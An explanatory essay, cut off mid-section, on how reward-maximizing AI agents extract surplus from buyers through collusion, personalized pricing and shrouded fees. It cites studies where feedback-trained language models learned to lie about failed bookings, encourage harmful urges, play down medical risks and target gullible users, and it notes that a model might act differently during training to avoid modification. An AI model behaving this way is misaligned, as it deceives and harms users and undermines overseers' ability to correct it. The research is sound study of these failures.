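# How reward-maximizing AI agents extract surplus from users: exploitation, collusion, audits and constraints

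## Consumer surplus, market power and reward-maximizing agents

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal with little supervision. Agents now set prices, recommend products, negotiate and make purchases. Developers train many of them by adjusting them to increase a reward, a number that scores their actions. When the reward is profit, a sales commission or a customer's approval, training can produce conduct that raises the score and leaves customers poorer. Firms run by people also have an incentive to gain at their customers' expense. Industrial organization, the branch of economics that studies markets with few sellers, has long studied how to measure what buyers lose and how to recognise prices above the competitive level.

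### Who keeps the gains from a sale

Suppose ten buyers each want one unit of a good. One would pay at most 1 dollar, another at most 2, and so on up to 10. These maximum prices are the buyers' willingness to pay. Each unit costs 1 dollar to make.

At a price of 1 dollar, all ten buyers buy the good. The buyer who would have paid 10 dollars gains 9, the next gains 8, and so on down to the buyer who values the good at 1 dollar and breaks even. These gains add up to 45 dollars. Economists call this total consumer surplus, which is the most buyers would have paid for their purchases minus what they did pay. The seller only covers its costs.

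A lone seller who must charge everyone the same price maximizes profit at 6 dollars. Five people buy, each paying 5 dollars above cost, so the profit is 25 dollars, compared with 24 at a price of 5 or 7. The buyers keep 10 dollars of surplus. Another 10 dollars of surplus is lost because people who value the good at 2 to 5 dollars don't buy it, even though they would pay more than it costs to make.

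| How the seller prices | Buyers keep | Seller earns | Nobody gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dollar for everyone | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 dollars for everyone | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| Each buyer's full value | 0 | 45 | 0 |

In the bottom row, everyone who values the good above its cost gets it, and the total gain is as large as at 1 dollar, yet the buyers are no better off than if the good did not exist. The total gain therefore doesn't show whether a seller is exploiting anyone, so consumer surplus is the better measure. Few sellers know every buyer's value, but a seller with partial knowledge can still charge different groups different prices. *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) proves that buyers can then end up with anything from nothing to more than they keep at the single monopoly price.

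### Competitive, monopoly and supracompetitive prices

The lone seller can hold the price at 6 because buyers have nowhere else to go. This ability to keep a price above cost without losing all the trade is called market power. If a second seller offers the same good at the same cost and both charge 6, they split the profit and earn 12.50 each. Either one could charge 5, win all six buyers willing to pay that, and earn 24. The other can respond in the same way, so the sellers keep undercutting each other in smaller and smaller steps until the price is close to the cost of 1 dollar. At that point neither seller can gain by changing only its own price, a situation called a Nash equilibrium.

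The competitive price is the price in that equilibrium when the sellers meet only once. The monopoly price is the single price that maximizes the sellers' joint profit, here 6 dollars. Any price above the competitive one is supracompetitive, whatever its cause. Researchers often use a collusion index to report where an average price falls between the two, with 0 for the competitive price and 1 for the monopoly price. An average price of 4 dollars in the ten-buyer market gives an index of 0.6.

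A competitive price can be well above cost when sellers' goods differ, because some buyers will pay more for the version they prefer. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives an example with two sellers whose costs are 0.10 and 0.20, and buyers whose values for each good are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In competitive equilibrium, the prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. If the sellers instead charge about 0.60 and 0.66, their combined profit is higher. A high margin is therefore weak evidence of collusion, and an investigator needs to know something about demand to tell that 0.50 is the competitive price and 0.60 is not.

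When sellers compete every day, each must consider how its rival will respond to a price cut. A seller that cuts its price to 5 dollars earns an extra 11.50 today, but its rival may charge 1 dollar from tomorrow and for a long time after, which would cost the first seller 12.50 a day. If both expect this, both can keep their price at 6 dollars without communicating. This is tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. As Hartline and colleagues recount, the US Supreme Court described it in 1993 as a process "not in itself unlawful", and American courts have come to look for an express agreement before finding liability.

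### Reward, regret and swap regret

A pricing agent is software that sets prices for a seller. It seldom starts with an accurate estimate of demand, so it tries different prices, records the profit and shifts toward the prices that earned more. Some of the best-known experiments use Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each situation.

A system that learns by trial and error doesn't need to understand why an action raises its reward. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes a shopping platform that finds its revenue rises when its ranking favours the sellers who bid most. In this account, this happens because the AI agents shopping for customers tend to pick whatever is near the top of a list, and the platform can profit from that bias without identifying it.

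One way to judge a learner is in hindsight. Regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single fixed action throughout. Swap regret is how much more it would have earned by replacing each action, wherever it used that action, with the best substitute for it. Write u(p, t) for the profit that price p would have brought in round t, pₜ for the price the seller actually charged, and σ for a rule that assigns a substitute to every price. Then:

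Regret = maxₚ Σₜ u(p, t) − Σₜ u(pₜ, t)

Swap regret = max over σ of Σₜ u(σ(pₜ), t) − Σₜ u(pₜ, t)

*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) notes that ordinary regret is the special case in which σ assigns every price the same substitute. Swap regret is therefore always at least as large as ordinary regret. A learner has "no regret" if its average regret per round shrinks toward zero over time.

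Both sums hold the rival's prices fixed and ignore how the rival would have responded to a change. That makes them useful for spotting collusion. Two sellers who keep the price at 6 earn 12.50 a day each. Against a rival at 6, a steady price of 5 would have earned 24, so each seller has regret of at least 11.50 a day. A seller that was only choosing the most profitable response to its rival's prices would not pass up that much for long.

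Ordinary regret stops working as a signal once a seller can tell one kind of customer from another. Suppose the ten buyers come on weekdays, and only five people come at weekends, each of whom values the good at 3 dollars. A seller that charges 8 dollars on weekdays and 3 dollars at weekends earns 21 + 10 = 31 dollars over one weekday and one weekend day.

- Regret: the best single price, 3 dollars, would have earned 16 + 10 = 26, which is less than 31, so there is none.
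- Swap regret: a price of 6 wherever the seller charged 8 would have earned 25 + 10 = 35, so swap regret is 4.

The weekday price is too high even for a monopolist, but the seller's skill in matching prices to days hides this. Hartline and colleagues build a collusive version of the example, in which one seller can recognise buyers who value both goods at 0.50 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, which is also its rival's price. The seller could not have earned more by charging everyone a single price, but it could have by replacing 0.66 with 0.60. They therefore base their definition of non-collusion on swap regret, which they call calibrated regret. The example needs a third price because a learner with only two actions and no regret also has no swap regret, as Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*.

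Swap regret also affects whether an opponent can manipulate a learner. Many standard algorithms favour whichever action has earned the most so far. Deng and colleagues constructed a game in which an opponent exploits this by playing one move for the first half of the rounds and another for the second half, so that the learner keeps acting on outdated results. The opponent averages about 1 per round, whereas committing in advance to a fixed strategy would have earned it at most 0. Against a learner with no swap regret, no opponent can do better than that commitment payoff. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) applies the same method to pricing. A seller charges 1 for a long stretch and then 3 for a slightly longer one, which leads the rival's algorithm to collude. In both sellers' records, regret then vanishes but swap regret does not.

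### Whose payoff the reward measures

A pricing agent works for a seller, and its reward is the seller's profit or revenue, which measures the seller's payoff fairly accurately. Buyers' gains affect that reward only to the extent that disappointed buyers leave. An agent that settles on 6 dollars in the ten-buyer market is doing what its owner deployed it to do, and its reward does not count the 35 dollars of consumer surplus that buyers lose.

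Someone other than the user often pays for an assistant, a conversational model that advises the user. A reward based on commissions or advertising revenue measures the payer's payoff. A reward based on the user's own rating can also fail to measure the user's payoff, a problem examined in *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024). In the paper's model, the adviser's payoff can depend on the conversation and the facts, but never on how things turn out for the user afterwards. A rating given on the spot measures how helpful the advice seemed, so striking advice, or advice to change course, can outscore balanced advice. In one of the paper's examples, a perfectly rational user gains nothing from an adviser that only ever provides accurate information.

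Buying agents search, negotiate or buy for a user. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) lists ChatGPT's agent mode and Amazon's Rufus as products already on the market, and mentions similar tools for sellers. Some buying agents give the user a shortlist and others make the choice themselves, and *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models both kinds. In that model, the agent that chooses picks the product with the highest true value to the consumer. A real buying agent has no access to true value. Its reward is meant to measure the user's payoff but scores a proxy, such as a completed purchase or a match with the preferences the user typed in.

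Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe two harms from that gap. The user gets a worse basket of goods at current prices, and if many agents err in the same direction or a third party manipulates them, prices stop reflecting what people want. But errors can also benefit buyers. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2024 model by Dai and Koh in which errors in AI purchasing push prices down, in some cases by enough to leave consumers better off despite them.

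### Why a reward is an incomplete contract

Economists study a closely related problem in contracts between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. No contract covers every contingency, because people make drafting mistakes, some terms are impossible to enforce, and thinking everything through takes more effort than it is worth. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued in 2018 that a reward function is incomplete in the same way. The designer is the principal, the AI system is the agent, and the reward includes only some of what the designer cares about.

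Human contracts work despite their gaps because law, custom and ordinary decency fill them. A shop assistant on commission who is told to sell as much as possible does not need a clause forbidding lies about which cakes contain nuts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function comes with none of these, and they propose research on AI systems that could fill gaps the way people do.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a formal model of what happens to the things a reward leaves out. The principal cares about L attributes of the world, but the reward includes only J of them, with J smaller than L. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute means less of another. The paper proves that if the optimization converges, every attribute the reward omits ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the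 optimizer could lower it a little, use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute and score higher, so the optimization would not have converged.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two because they are easier to measure. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. A designer who checked only during the early phase would conclude that the reward worked. They also show that the damage has no limit when, roughly, the omitted attributes can fall so far that no gain in the rewarded ones makes up for the loss.

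The assumption that everything competes for the same resources holds almost exactly for prices, though it is a strong one, and in many other settings an omitted attribute would be left alone. Once a sale is going ahead, every dollar the buyer keeps is a dollar the seller does not earn. The theorem therefore implies that a pricing agent that can charge each of the ten buyers separately will reduce consumer surplus to its minimum, shown in the bottom row of the table. That minimum is zero because buyers can refuse a deal that would leave them worse off, but this is true only if they judge the deal correctly. Someone who overlooks a fee or believes a false description can pay more than the good is worth to them, which can push consumer surplus below zero.

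### Where the model of a rational maximizer fits badly

All of this assumes that the agent maximizes its reward. That is a sensible starting point for a Q-learning program with profit as its reward, even if the program may stop learning before it finds the best price. The assumption is harder to justify for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most recent agents. Developers first train them to predict text, then tune them on human ratings or written principles, and then add instructions, so no single formula describes what the finished model pursues. Hadfield and Koh conclude that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They cite several experiments in which language models chose consistently, as the textbook agent would, but also other work that failed to find stable preferences.

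The newer experiments are mixed as well. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, reran classic experiments on double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both call out offers, with language models in place of people. Human traders reach the equilibrium price quickly, but the models took longer or never reached it, and results varied widely between model families and between buyers and sellers. In simulated asset markets, *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that economists' usual assumption that traders' forecasts make full use of what they know holds when every trader is the same frontier model, but not for language models in general. Instructions also affect how models play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. According to the studies reviewed in *Do LLM Agents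 Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), language models reject low offers much as people do, unless the prompt tells them to act as pure maximizers.

An agent that acts irrationally is no safer for the buyer. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) put agents based on GPT-5.1 into markets for expert services such as repairs, where the customer cannot tell which treatment is necessary. In the standard theory, customers infer an expert's incentives from the markups, expecting an expert who earns more on the expensive repair to recommend it too often. The GPT-5.1 experts set prices without regard to these incentives and regularly offered deals on which the customer would lose money on average. They were dishonest both by default and when prompted to maximize their own position. In one-off encounters without legal liability, trade largely broke down, which left both sides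 worse off than the theory predicts with a rational expert.

Economists also usually take preferences as given, whereas a developer can retrain a model in response to its behaviour. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists this among its open problems because a model that can recognise training may behave differently during it to avoid being modified. A flawed reward can also do more harm when the agent is more capable. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites a 2022 paper by Alexander Pan and colleagues, which found that more capable agents often scored higher than weaker ones on a misspecified reward but lower on what the designer wanted.

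## Prices and fees fitted to each user

A seller that knew every buyer's willingness to pay could take the whole gain from trade. A pricing agent that deals with many users can get part of the way there by experimenting to learn what each user will pay and which charges users overlook.

### Learning what each user will pay

Personalized pricing means charging different users different prices according to data about them, such as their location, job or past purchases. An agent can learn to do this in four steps:

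1. Offer the same product to different users at different prices, ideally at random. Instacart, the grocery delivery company, has run price tests of this kind.
2. Record who buys.
3. Estimate demand from the records: P(buy | p, x), the probability that a user with data x buys at price p.
4. Charge each new user the price that maximizes expected profit, (p − c) × P(buy | p, x), where c is the cost of serving that user.

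Random prices matter because a seller that had always charged more in rich neighbourhoods would see many purchases at high prices and wrongly conclude that price hardly affects sales.

In step 4, raising the price by a dollar earns one more dollar from a user who still buys and loses the whole margin on a user who stops buying. The best price balances the two:

p = c + P / (−dP/dp)

Suppose a product costs nothing to supply. One type of user is certain to buy it at a price of zero, and the probability falls by one percentage point for each dollar added, so the most profitable price is 50 dollars. A second type is also certain to buy at zero, but the probability falls half as fast, so the most profitable price is 100 dollars. At these prices, both types buy half the time, but the second pays twice as much. Income and need aren't part of this calculation, so they affect the price only if they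 help to predict purchases.

### How much buyers can keep

In the ten-buyer market, a little data helps both sides, and more data then hurts the buyers.

| What the seller can tell | Prices | Seller earns | Buyers keep | Nobody gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Who values the good at 5 or more | 3 and 6 | 29 | 11 | 5 |
| Also who values it at 8 or more | 3, 5 and 8 | 37 | 7 | 1 |
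| Every buyer's value | Each buyer's value | 45 | 0 | 0 |

With the first piece of data, the seller can charge low-value buyers 3 dollars without cutting the price for everyone else, and two more people buy. With the second, it can charge 8 dollars to the three people who value the good most, and buyers as a group end up with less surplus than they had at the single price.

Three limits apply to any such division of buyers into groups. Buyers can't end up worse off than if they hadn't bought. The seller can't earn less than it does at the best single price, because it can always ignore the data. And the two sides together can't get more than the total gain from trade. Bergemann and colleagues prove that for every split within these limits, some grouping produces it. In the ten-buyer market, the seller therefore gets at least 25 dollars, and the buyers can keep anything from 0 to 20 dollars.

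The grouping that leaves buyers with 20 mixes people with low and high values so that the seller has no reason to charge the high price. If each of the ten buyers stands for 17 people, the first group can contain all 17 people who value the good at 2 dollars and one person from each higher value, 3 to 10. At a price of 2 dollars, all 25 people buy and the seller makes 1 dollar on each, for a profit of 25 dollars. At 6 dollars, five people buy and the seller makes 5 dollars on each, for the same profit. Every other price earns less, so the seller loses nothing by charging 2. Repeating this with the people left over produces groups that pay 3, 4 and 5 dollars, and a last group that pays 6. The seller earns the same as before, but everyone who values the good above its cost now gets it.

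A seller that cares only about profit has no reason to set up these groups. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that an internet company might do so if it held the data and wanted buyers to benefit. It would have to randomly assign different prices to people who value the product equally, so buyers would still have a reason to hide what they would pay. A pricing agent that controls its own data will split a group whenever doing so raises profit, which leads toward the bottom row of the table.

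The upper limit of 20 dollars is specific to these ten buyers. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, Tekdir (2026) fixes only the range of possible values and calculates the most that buyers could keep in any market. If values can lie anywhere up to some maximum, buyers keep at most about 37 percent of that maximum on average (the maximum divided by e, the base of natural logarithms). A market can reach this limit with one price for everyone, so the best case for buyers requires no personal data.

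### The ZipRecruiter experiments

Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, tested prices at ZipRecruiter, a website where employers pay a monthly fee to find job applicants. In 2015 small employers paid 99 dollars a month. They randomly assigned 7,867 prospective customers to ten prices between 19 and 399 dollars. Only a quarter fewer customers bought at 199 dollars than at 99. Since an extra customer cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing, the old price was far below the most profitable one.

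For x they used twelve answers that employers gave when they registered, such as their state, the type of job and the benefits on offer, coded as 133 yes-or-no variables. Each variable could change both how likely an employer was to buy and how strongly it reacted to price. A statistical method called LASSO dropped the variables that predicted little, and 100 repetitions on reweighted data gave a measure of the uncertainty. The model then produced these predictions, in dollars per prospective customer:

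| Pricing | Monthly price | Revenue | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single price | 327 | 39.01 | 95.22 |
| Personalized | 126 to 6,292 | 46.57 | 71.41 |
| Personalized, at most 499 | 126 to 499 | 42.21 | 93.28 |

Personalized pricing raised revenue by 19 percent and cut consumer surplus by 25 percent compared with the best single price. Buyers lost about three dollars for every dollar the seller gained. The losses fell on the employers willing to pay the most, while 63 percent of employers got a price below 327 dollars. Smaller firms did better. The typical employer with low willingness to pay had about 10 staff, compared with 20 for those with high willingness to pay.

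A second experiment tested the prices on about 5,300 new small employers. Revenue per prospective customer was $22.57 at the old price of $99, $37.79 at a single price of $249, and $41.59 with personalized prices. All three figures were close to the model's predictions. The 10 percent gain from personalizing prices (p = 0.069) was less certain than the gain from raising the single price to $249.

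In that experiment, ZipRecruiter's managers capped prices at 499 dollars. About a quarter of the model's recommended prices were above 399 dollars, the highest price in its data, and many exceeded 1,000. The cap reduces the loss of consumer surplus from 25 percent to 2 percent, and the seller still gains 8 percent. The managers wanted it partly because they expected very high prices to create ill will, which would not deter an agent rewarded only for this month's revenue.

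Restricting the data protected buyers less reliably. Dubé and Misra recalculated the prices for a seller allowed to use only some of six groups of variables. In every case, buyers did worse than at the seller's most profitable single price, and some restrictions left them even worse off than when the seller used all six groups.

### Does personalized pricing help poorer buyers?

CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, argues that price-sensitive customers often have lower incomes, so discounts aimed at them can make a market fairer. Citing the ZipRecruiter study, it says more than 60 percent of consumers "actually pay less" under personalization, mainly people with tighter budgets or less urgent needs.

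Dubé and Misra also calculated welfare in ways that give more weight to buyers who get little surplus. Compared with the single price of 327 dollars, personalized pricing raises this weighted welfare by 1 percent when the extra weight is moderate and by 39 percent when it is stronger. A regulator that cared enough about equality could reasonably prefer personalized pricing.

But the buyers were businesses, so the experiment provides little evidence about poor households. "Pay less" also means less than 327 dollars, a price ZipRecruiter did not charge. Every recommended personalized price was above the 99 dollars small employers had been paying. Dubé and Misra defend the comparison with 327 dollars by arguing that a maturing company would have found its best single price anyway, and ZipRecruiter did soon raise its price to 249 dollars. Compared with that price, however, the capped personalized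 prices reduce consumer surplus by 11 percent and are better only on the stronger equality measure.

CCIA also says the people who gain from personalized pricing are those who would have turned down a single price. That is surely true of some of them, but other people turned down the higher personalized prices. The model predicted that about 12 percent of employers would buy under each scheme, and in the second experiment the share was about 15 percent both at 249 dollars and at personalized prices.

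The argument depends on willingness to pay rising with income. It often does, but it also rises with urgency and a lack of alternatives. Someone without a car who can reach only one pharmacy may accept a high price on a low income, and the formula in step 4 will set a high price. CCIA's point about competition is stronger. It cites theoretical work by Armstrong and Vickers in which rivals that can identify each other's customers use targeted discounts to win them over, which lowers average prices. The ZipRecruiter results can't confirm or refute this, because they come from one seller whose rivals were not expected to react.

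### Inferring willingness to pay from conversation

A conversation can reveal much more about a user than a registration form. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a language model shop for headphones on behalf of imaginary consumers, talking to a seller's agent for up to four turns. Some buying agents received a description of the consumer, such as a consultant who flies often, with no dollar figure. Others received a maximum budget and strict instructions to keep it secret. Another model then read each conversation and guessed the most the consumer would pay. The 720 conversations covered consumers meant to value the headphones at 50 to 500 dollars.

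When the buying agent had a description of the consumer, the guesses rose by 1.00 dollar for every dollar of intended value and missed by 48 dollars on average. When it had a secret budget, they rose by only 0.21 dollars. Deleting every mention of the consumer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations barely helped, as the guesses still rose by 0.93 dollars. The way the agent shopped revealed the consumer's value, for instance through which features it asked about and whether it hesitated over a 40-dollar difference. Telling the agent to keep quiet about money therefore can't fix the leak. The researchers wrote each description to suggest a particular price level, so real people's willingness to pay may be harder to infer from what they tell an agent about themselves.

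A seller's agent can also learn to use such information without anyone telling it to. In *Learning to Sell* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a fairly small language model sold three similar products to three simulated buyers and could send only seven messages in total. Each buyer's hidden values lay between 40 and 115 percent of the list price. Apart from a penalty for breaking the rules, the reward was the share of the total list-price margin that the seller captured.

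Training raised that share from 0.184 to 0.425. The much larger GPT-5.4, without this training, reached 0.315. The trained seller closed 65 percent of deals, down from 66 percent before training, while GPT-5.4 closed 78 percent. The trained model had learned to turn down poor offers and find out who would pay more. In one negotiation over video recorders, a buyer opened with 40 dollars for the cheapest model. The seller refused and quoted 160 for a better one, which had cost it 56. The buyer offered 140, and the seller accepted. The recorder was worth 147.60 to that buyer, so the buyer kept less than 8 dollars of the sale's total gain of about 92.

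Only part of the extra profit came out of the buyers' share, because the trained seller was also better at matching products to the people who valued them most, which increases the total gain. The reward did not count any amount above the list price, so training gave the model no incentive to charge more than that, though a seller could easily remove this limit.

Without such training, language models are weaker at this. *PrefBench* (2026) tested untrained models as sellers that did not know how much buyers were willing to pay, and found that how often they reach agreement can greatly overstate how well they price. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that the best sellers open far above cost and lower their price gradually over several rounds. Buyers who concede quickly reveal their willingness to pay and lose the most. Even a user's own agent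 can respond to signs of wealth. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) found that 8 of 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users who had made the same request.

### Fees that buyers overlook

An agent can use the same trial and error to set the rest of an offer, including the size of a fee, the page where it appears and the number of steps needed to cancel. An agent rewarded for revenue will put a charge on the last page if revenue is highest there. Economists use the term "shrouded fee" for a charge that some buyers overlook when they choose a product and pay later. Printer ink is a classic example. In a 2003 survey, only 3 percent of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine.

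*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) shows why competition can fail to remove a hidden fee, even though an honest rival could point it out to attract customers. In its example, hotels compete for guests. A room costs c to provide, and each hotel can add a fee for extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost it nothing. A share α of guests are myopic, meaning they compare room prices and don't think about the fee. The rest are sophisticated, meaning they expect the fee and can avoid it with some effort, worth e, for example by bringing a mobile phone. The highest fee a hotel can charge is F, because guests would complain or leave if it charged more.

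A hotel that hides its fee has two sensible choices. It can charge e, which everyone will pay, or it can charge F, which only the myopic guests will pay. The high fee earns αF per guest on average, so it is better whenever

αF > e, or α > e/F

Competition then pushes the room price down until revenue just covers cost:

room price = c − αF

If hotels have some market power, they add a profit margin to this price. Without that margin, myopic guests pay c − αF + F in total, which is more than c. Sophisticated guests pay c − αF and spend e on avoiding the fee, which comes to less than c.

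If a room costs a hotel 100 dollars to provide, the maximum fee is 20, avoiding the fee takes effort worth 10, and three quarters of guests are myopic, the room price is 85. Myopic guests pay 105, and the total for sophisticated guests is 95, including their effort. An honest hotel that opens next door, charges 100 with no fee, and advertises this gains none of these guests. Those who miss the advertisement compare 85 with 100 and stay where they are. Those who notice it learn about the other hotels' fee and realise that they can avoid it, so they also stay, because 95 is less than 100. Gabaix and Laibson use the term "curse of debiasing" for this situation, in which a firm teaches its rivals' customers to avoid a fee but doesn't win their business.

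If fewer than half the guests were myopic, the model would have an equilibrium in which hotels openly charge a fee of 10 and everyone pays 100 in total. Hotels earn the same profit whether the fee is hidden or open, because competition returns the fee revenue to guests through cheaper rooms. The hidden fee mainly moves money from myopic guests to sophisticated ones, who waste effort avoiding it. Some myopic guests would do better to stay at home. For example, one who values the room at 90 books it at 85, pays 105 once the fee is added, and loses 15.

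Gabaix and Laibson assume that hotels can't tell the two kinds of guest apart. A pricing agent with personal data might be able to, and the effect would depend on competition. Rival hotels would compete for the profitable myopic guests by offering them even cheaper rooms, until those guests also paid 100 in total. A hotel without rivals could keep the fees. Guests can also learn from experience, and Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay less in such fees the longer they hold an account. But new customers keep arriving, and firms invent new fees. An agent that constantly tests variations could invent them faster.

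### What happens when some renters get assistants

An assistant that reads the terms and cancels unwanted extras helps its user avoid fees, as sophisticated guests already do. In the model, this could leave guests without one worse off. If half of hotel guests, chosen at random, get an assistant that avoids the fee without effort, only 37.5 percent of guests still pay it. The room price rises from 85 to 92.50, and a myopic guest without an assistant pays 112.50 in total instead of 105.

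In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) tested this in a simulated car rental market where language models played the renters, the assistants and six competing sellers. Each of 200 renters had a day of appointments and errands, and anyone who didn't get a car paid 120 dollars for taxis. Sellers listed cars at around 70 dollars a day, below their cost of 80, and made up the difference with two fees in a twenty-clause contract. One was a refuelling charge of up to 15 dollars, which renters could avoid only by driving to a pump. The other was a pre-selected add-on of up to 12 dollars, which an assistant could cancel online.

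The sellers could change their daily rates and fees with advice from a pricing tool. They could also choose where to disclose the fees and whether to make cancellation harder, for instance by requiring a phone call. They never knew who had an assistant.

Huang and Xiao gave assistants to half the renters and never gave one to a tenth of the population, so that they could measure the effect on bystanders. They ran each market in several copies with the same renters and the same random events: one without assistants, one with assistants and sellers held to their old terms, and one with assistants and sellers free to adapt. The main results come from the last 8 of 24 periods in thirty such markets.

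When sellers did not adapt, renters whose assistants could cancel the add-on spent 13.7 dollars less per day. Once sellers adapted, the saving fell to 8.7 dollars, of which 5.0 came from lower bills and 3.7 from getting a car more often. Without assistants, these renters had no car at the end of about 15 percent of days, often because they never finished a booking, but with assistants they almost always got one.

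Before running the markets, Huang and Xiao had made a forecast with simple rule-following sellers and renters. The language-model sellers passed on less of their loss than it predicted:

| Effect after sellers adapted | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saving for renters with assistants, dollars per day | 5.6 | 8.7 ± 1.4 |
| Rise in the daily rate, dollars | 9.6 | 4.4 ± 1.8 |
| Share of lost fee revenue that sellers recovered | 66% | 55% ± 31 |
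| Extra cost to renters without assistants, dollars per day | 3.6 | 0.4 ± 0.9 |

The last row covers the case that raised concern in theory, and it shows no detectable burden. Sellers raised their daily rates, but they also cut their fees, and some dropped them altogether. Renters without assistants paid the add-on on far fewer rentals, which roughly offset the higher rate. The average combines a burden of 1.7 dollars, give or take 1.6, in the first ten markets with a small saving, within the noise, in the twenty later ones. Prices were also still changing at the end.

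The simulated renters read the terms on 83 percent of days, whereas in field tracking 1 percent or less of human shoppers opened a licence agreement. But the renters often failed to act on what they read, and cancelled the add-on in time on only 36 percent of rentals. That rose to 97 percent when an assistant could cancel for them and 93 percent when it could only advise. Advice may work less well on people who follow it less faithfully than the simulated renters did. For real shoppers, Huang and Xiao cite a randomized field experiment in which a tool that showed the full price removed most of what its users overpaid because of late-added fees. Sellers can also make assistants less effective. When they accepted cancellations only by phone, simulated renters with an assistant succeeded just 13 percent of the time.

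The effect on people without assistants depended on how the sellers behaved. When Huang and Xiao replaced the renters with simple programs that didn't read the terms, the language-model sellers kept their fees high, half of them obstructed cancellation, and people without assistants paid 5.6 dollars a day more. When a different family of language models played every role, fees were low from the start, and people without assistants saved 4.7 dollars. Changing only the sellers' model eliminated most of the fees.

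In six markets, the pricing tool also set the fees, and the sellers knew this in advance. Sellers charged no fees in 89 percent of cases, up from 19 percent. The average saving over all 24 periods from having an assistant fell from 10.4 to 5.1 dollars, because there were few fees left to avoid.

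## Manipulation learned from user feedback

When users rate an assistant's advice on the spot, their ratings measure only how helpful it seemed. Training the assistant on those ratings can widen the gap between how helpful its advice seems and how much it benefits users. Such an assistant still looks safer than a seller's pricing agent, because the people it serves decide what counts as good work.

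### Why a higher rating can mean a worse outcome

Suppose 100 users ask an assistant whether to buy an extended warranty. It costs 60 dollars and is worth 20 to each of them, so anyone who buys it loses 40. Users follow the advice and rate it before they learn what the warranty is worth. Ninety-eight of them like candour, and each has an 80 percent chance of approving of a warning and a 30 percent chance of approving of an endorsement. The other two badly want the warranty, and their chances of approving are 20 percent for a warning and 90 percent for an endorsement.

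| What the assistant does | Expected thumbs-up | Users' total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Warns everyone | 78.8 | 0 |
| Endorses the warranty to everyone | 31.2 | 4,000 dollars |
| Endorses it only to the two who want it | 80.2 | 80 dollars |

Training that maximizes approval favours the bottom row. The loss averages 80 cents per user, and someone who checked the advice given to a few random users would probably find nothing wrong.

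The assistant doesn't have to be sure who wants agreement. If the clues in a conversation put the chance at q, endorsing the warranty earns more approval whenever

0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) > 0.2q + 0.8(1 − q), or q > 5/12

That is about 42 percent, so some users who would have preferred candour get the bad advice too.

### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training finds such strategies by itself. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and repeated four steps until ratings stopped rising:

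1. The model talks to simulated users, drawing on about 128,000 opening situations.
2. Another language model plays the user and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization makes the approved kind of reply more likely and the disapproved kind less likely.

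This algorithm suits the data companies actually have, which is mostly thumbs on single replies and seldom a choice between two replies to the same question. The situations fell into four groups:

| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned | Average rating before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling | To encourage it | 4.30 → 8.61 |
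| Booking help | News that the booking worked | To lie that it had | 2.91 → 8.28 |
| Advice on a risky step | A good experience after taking it | To play down the risk | 8.35 → 9.50 |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with extreme views | 6.76 → 9.62 |

In the booking setting, the tool always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to announce a successful booking even when the error message included an instruction not to give false information. In the risky-step setting, users were undecided about taking the step, and those who took it reported that it felt good, which raised their later ratings. One trained model told a transplant patient that missing a dose of anti-rejection medicine probably wouldn't make a huge difference.

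Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the risky-step conversations, but harmful conduct appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues got the same result with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. The conduct also spread between settings, and a model trained only on risky-step advice consistently lied about bookings.

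### How the model picked out its targets

At first, every simulated therapy user rewarded harmful encouragement, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore cut the share of such users, whom they call gameable, to 2 percent. They also gave the model a short profile of each user, much like the memory feature in commercial chatbots. The profiles described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the other users as independent.

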